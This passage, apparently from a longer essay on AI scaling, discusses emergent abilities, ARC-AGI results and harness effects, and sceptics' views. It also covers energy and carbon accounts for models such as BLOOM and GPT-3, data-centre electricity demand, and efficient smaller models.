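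*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced such jumps to a change inside the network. To continue a repeated sequence, for instance, a model has to learn which earlier token to look back at, and it tends to learn this abruptly. When the researchers copied the learned pattern into a version of the same model saved shortly before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. They trained models of five sizes, ten times each. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten runs learned the repetition task, while some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it sooner on average.

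If the same holds for large models, scale raises the odds that a model acquires an ability but doesn't determine the size at which it will. That partly answers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint that no result could count against claims of sudden abilities, since researchers can test a prediction about the share of successful runs. However, nobody can afford hundreds of runs at the largest scale, and the models in Baherwani and colleagues' study had less than a thousandth as many parameters as Minerva.

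Forecasting a particular skill remains difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Performance can also jump without any increase in scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that abruptly got much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

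### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet's objection to scaling applies even if scores rise smoothly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a test should measure how well a system copes with a new task, because skill at a familiar one may reflect only prior knowledge and practice. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) summarises his view that developers can produce that kind of skill with enough data and computing power. The model fills in the gaps between examples it has seen, and more scale only widens the range of those examples.

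His ARC-AGI puzzles test this. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver must work out the rule for the change and apply it to a new grid. Every test puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires only basic notions that people share, such as objects and counting. Memorising other puzzles should therefore help little.

For years Chollet's prediction seemed correct. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the first version of the test. Then in December 2024 o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computation. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so better next-token prediction cannot explain the difference. Chollet was right that this much pretraining was not enough, but reinforcement learning and long reasoning made up most of the shortfall.

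AI systems have taken less time to reach high scores on harder versions of the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. The winning programs run offline, without access to a big laboratory's model. They use symbolic reasoning and adapt to each puzzle during the test. Their success is evidence that machines can solve unfamiliar puzzles, but only weak evidence that larger models do better.

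ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive worlds that have no stated rules or goal. The solver has to explore, work out what counts as success, and plan. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7%. It used the organisers' standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's own harness it scored 99.9%, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, also with a special harness.

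Constantin's title goes too far, since the model was the same in both tests and still had to work out the rules. But changing the surrounding software shifted the score by 37 points, which makes it hard to treat either score as a measure of the model alone, and harder still to credit the result to size. Even the lower score contradicts the claim that language models can't handle anything new. The results still allow a narrower version of Chollet's argument, that pretraining alone does not give a model this ability and something else has to supply it.

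### What sceptics still dispute

Gary Marcus has moved to roughly this position. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the model impressive and says its methods vindicate him. While exploring an ARC-AGI-3 world, Astra wrote itself compact notes on the current level, the positions of objects and the effect of each control. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of this kind. A supporter of scaling could reply that a trained network produced the symbols without anyone building them in by hand, so the two sides can agree on the score and still disagree about whether it supports scaling.

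He still questions how robust the ability is. He expects such models to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to run into many problems with open-ended work in the real world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a similar point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks.

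This is a stronger argument than the older claim that models cannot reason, because all the successes above are on tasks with checkable answers. MATH problems have unique answers, a computer can check a Lean proof, and an ARC puzzle is either solved or not. Developers have no cheap and reliable way to score millions of attempts at a company strategy or a judgement about a historical source. Pretraining text, however, includes essays and histories as well as algebra. If pretraining scale were the main source of recent gains, one would expect open-ended work to have improved about as fast as mathematics. A widening gap between the two would point instead to reinforcement learning.

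## Evidence from accounts of cost: energy, money and smaller models

Some of the scientists in Ananthaswamy's feature wanted leaner systems because large models cost so much and use so much energy. Four months before the feature appeared, Luccioni and colleagues had published the first attempt to estimate the wider carbon footprint of a large language model, including the manufacture of its hardware and its use after training. They studied BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3. More than a thousand researchers built BLOOM on a French public supercomputer.

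### The footprint of one training run

BLOOM's final training run took 118 days and 1.08 million hours of chip time. Luccioni and colleagues could not meter the whole run, so they multiplied those hours by the chips' rated power of 400 watts and got 433 megawatt-hours. France's grid emits about 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which puts the run's estimated emissions at 24.7 tonnes.

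Most accounts at the time stopped there, but the team also measured how much power the computer drew when it was not training. The cooling, storage and network used 27 kilowatts with the servers off, and switching the servers on added 64. Training added another 109, so almost half the power went on keeping the machine ready. This overhead added 14.6 tonnes of emissions, and making the servers and chips added 11.2, bringing the total to 50.5 tonnes, about twice the first figure.

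Luccioni and colleagues compared BLOOM with three other models, counting only the electricity for training:

| Model | Parameters | Energy (MWh) | Grid emissions (g/kWh) | Training emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 | 429 | 502 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 1,066 | 330 | 352 |
| OPT (Meta) | 175 billion | 324 | 231 | 70 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 433 | 57 | 25 |

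GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM are almost the same size, yet their energy use differs by up to a factor of four and their emissions by up to a factor of twenty. GPT-3 used about three times as much energy as BLOOM, and its electricity caused 7.5 times the emissions per unit. BLOOM used 433 MWh, which would have caused about 186 tonnes of emissions on GPT-3's grid. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to its emissions unless one also knows the hardware, the amount of training text and the source of the electricity.

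The final training run caused only 37% of the emissions from the project's computing. Trial models, tests and data processing caused the rest. With overhead and manufacturing included, the whole project emitted about 124 tonnes, not counting the manufacture of network and cooling equipment.

It also leaves out the energy used to run the model after training. When the team ran a copy of BLOOM for users over 18 days, it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kilowatt-hours, or about 4 watt-hours (Wh) per request. Roughly three-quarters of this energy just kept the model loaded in memory. At that level of traffic, running the model would take 23 years to use as much energy as the final training run. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* estimates that ChatGPT, with 10 million users a day in 2023, took a few weeks to use as much energy as its training.

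### Newer models, single queries and the total

The figures for GPT-4's training emissions are outsiders' estimates. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) cites estimates of about 9,700 and 12,500 tonnes, and *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) arrives at 15,000. These totals would be 20 to 30 times GPT-3's emissions. Such estimates share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The method behind the highest estimate gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, at least four times the total that Luccioni and colleagues reached.

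Training the largest models now takes about 10²⁶ operations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI. The final training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. A run on this scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with perhaps $5 million for GPT-3. Final runs make up less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, so counting only the final run leaves out most of the cost of developing a model.

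Single queries now use much less energy. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh, down by a factor of 33 in a year. That figure covers the chips, the computers around them, idle machines and cooling, but not training, outside networks or users' own devices. A narrower method common in other studies would put the same prompt at 0.1 Wh. Sam Altman has given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query without explaining what the figure includes. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

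Some Gemini prompts may use far more energy than the median of 0.24 Wh, so nobody can work out Google's total by multiplying that figure by the number of prompts. Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use particularly large amounts of energy. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison shared an estimate from one heavy user of a coding agent that a day's use took as much energy as 4,400 typical queries, or about one run of a dishwasher.

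The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Consumption by centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%. The agency expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. In November 2026 it repeated its warning that data centre demand could double by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

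Short chatbot exchanges account for little of this. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each of them sent ten messages a day at 0.6 Wh per message, they would use about 2.2 TWh a year, less than half of one percent of what data centres consume. In 2023 Scientific American reported an estimate that answering every Google search with a chatbot would take as much power as Ireland uses. The IEA now estimates that all conventional internet searches use less than 4 TWh a year, a small fraction of Ireland's consumption. But it warns that video generation, long reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

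Spending has grown faster than electricity use. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA expected a further 75% rise in 2026, to about $700 billion. That is more than the world invests in oil and gas production. By October 2026, the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone totalled up to $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* These sums pay for training and running models and for ordinary cloud services, so only part of the money goes towards making models bigger.

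### How quickly small models catch up

In February 2023, just before Ananthaswamy's feature appeared, Meta's *LLaMA* reported that a model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens, applying Chinchilla's finding that a smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one. Training took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, and the model could run on a single graphics chip. Later that year, Microsoft's phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, matched some models five to ten times its size. Models this small can run on a phone or laptop, so users don't have to send private data to a company's servers.

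Phi-1.5 supports Gwern's view that efficient models come after expensive ones more strongly than LLaMA-13B does. Microsoft trained phi-1.5 largely on text that a larger language model had written, so it depended directly on that model. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on publicly available text, so in principle someone could have built it before GPT-3, though GPT-3 convinced many developers that such a model would be worth building.

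Estimates vary widely on how fast the resources needed for a fixed level of ability are falling. The 44-fold saving in Patel and Han's small experiment equals a factor of about 1.9 a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Those based on benchmark scores include the benefits of reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and a model that took little compute to train may need a great deal of test-time compute for each answer. For energy used per task, the IEA reports a fall of at least tenfold a year.

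Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. The run cost about $500,000 and used around half of GPT-3's training compute. The models were compared on prediction error, measured in bits per byte to allow for their different tokenizers. Both scored 0.202 on private code. Magic's model was slightly worse on research papers (0.407 against 0.404) and better on worked solutions to mathematical problems (0.647 against 0.678).

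Magic produced this result itself, on tests it designed. An outside firm, Fireworks, helped to confirm the rival models' scores, which guards against Magic understating them. The saving ranges from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 120-fold on computer science papers, and Magic deliberately gave low priority to topics such as local news and sport. The comparison also covers only pretraining. The 50-fold saving therefore applies to predicting code and science, not to everything DeepSeek's model can do.

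### What developers do with the savings

After the cheaper model, Magic trained another with ten times more compute for about $4 million. It reports that this model predicted text better than any open base model available. Magic estimates that reaching the same level with DeepSeek's methods would have cost more than $100 million.

To illustrate the choice, suppose that a training run costs $10 million and produces a model with Chinchilla's loss. Under the corrected formula, that loss is 1.97, about 0.15 above the floor of 1.82. A new method then makes training ten times more efficient at every scale.

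| | Cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | $10 million | 1.97 |
| New method, same model | $1 million | 1.97 |
| New method, same budget | $10 million | 1.92 |

With the old method, the better model would have cost $100 million. A developer who wants a leaner system would choose the second row, and one who wants to lead the field would choose the third. Both use the same invention, so "leaner" and "bigger" are not really opposites. Ostrovsky finds that growth in model size and demand has outweighed the savings so far, and that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year.

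The example assumes that the method helps equally at every scale, but many methods do not. Davidson illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. In his made-up numbers, it gives a 1.1-fold gain in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A small laboratory would save 9% of its compute and might reasonably not adopt it, while a large one would save 75%. Conversely, Magic found that many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones. In both cases, researchers need some large training runs to find out which methods save compute at that scale.

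### Is the pursuit of scale wasteful?

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, by Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker, accepts that scale is useful in some cases but argues that it gets too much attention, because many valuable jobs don't need it. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted seizure outcomes in epilepsy as well as deep learning did. A robot that can serve dishes used a network of 11 million parameters. For the tables of figures that businesses keep, methods based on decision trees are faster and more accurate than neural networks. General-purpose models also use more energy per query than models built for one task.

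They do not expect efficiency to solve the problem. When a technology gets cheaper, people often use so much more of it that total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. AlexNet's two graphics chips did work that had taken tens of thousands of ordinary processors, and developers responded by training on more and more of these chips. The IEA's figures fit this pattern. If energy per task fell tenfold in a year when AI data centres used 50% more electricity, those centres did the equivalent of about 15 times as much work.

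They also argue that scale concentrates power. Few universities can afford the experiments that reviewers now expect, and start-ups rent their computing from a few cloud companies. AI start-ups can spend 80–90% of their early funding on cloud services, and three cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. The companies that own the computers therefore have a large influence on what others study and sell.

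One of Varoquaux and colleagues' warnings now looks too pessimistic. They cited an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that data centres would use about 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2026. The IEA now does not expect annual use to reach 950 TWh before 2030, although the earlier projection also included cryptocurrency.

A defender of scale can reply that these examples are all narrow jobs with clear goals. General models are worth their extra energy when nobody knows the task in advance, or when no small model can do it, as with the local smoothing conjecture. A specialised model also needs its own data and engineers, which comparisons of energy per query leave out. The total footprint is also still modest compared with other industries. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, and Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of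 using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, concludes that chatbots are a small part of most people's footprint.

This is a good answer to the claim that large models are wasteful in general, but it does not justify using one for a job that a small model does equally well. Global averages also don't show the effects on people who live near the power plants. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in neighbourhoods near an xAI data centre after the company installed gas turbines.

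The reply is less convincing on the concentration of AI in a few large companies. If Magic's figures hold up, a start-up can now spend the price of a house to match a leading open model's predictions, which spreads access to abilities that recently cost far more. But a company with a thousand times as many chips can use the same methods, and it will gain most from those that work best at large scale.
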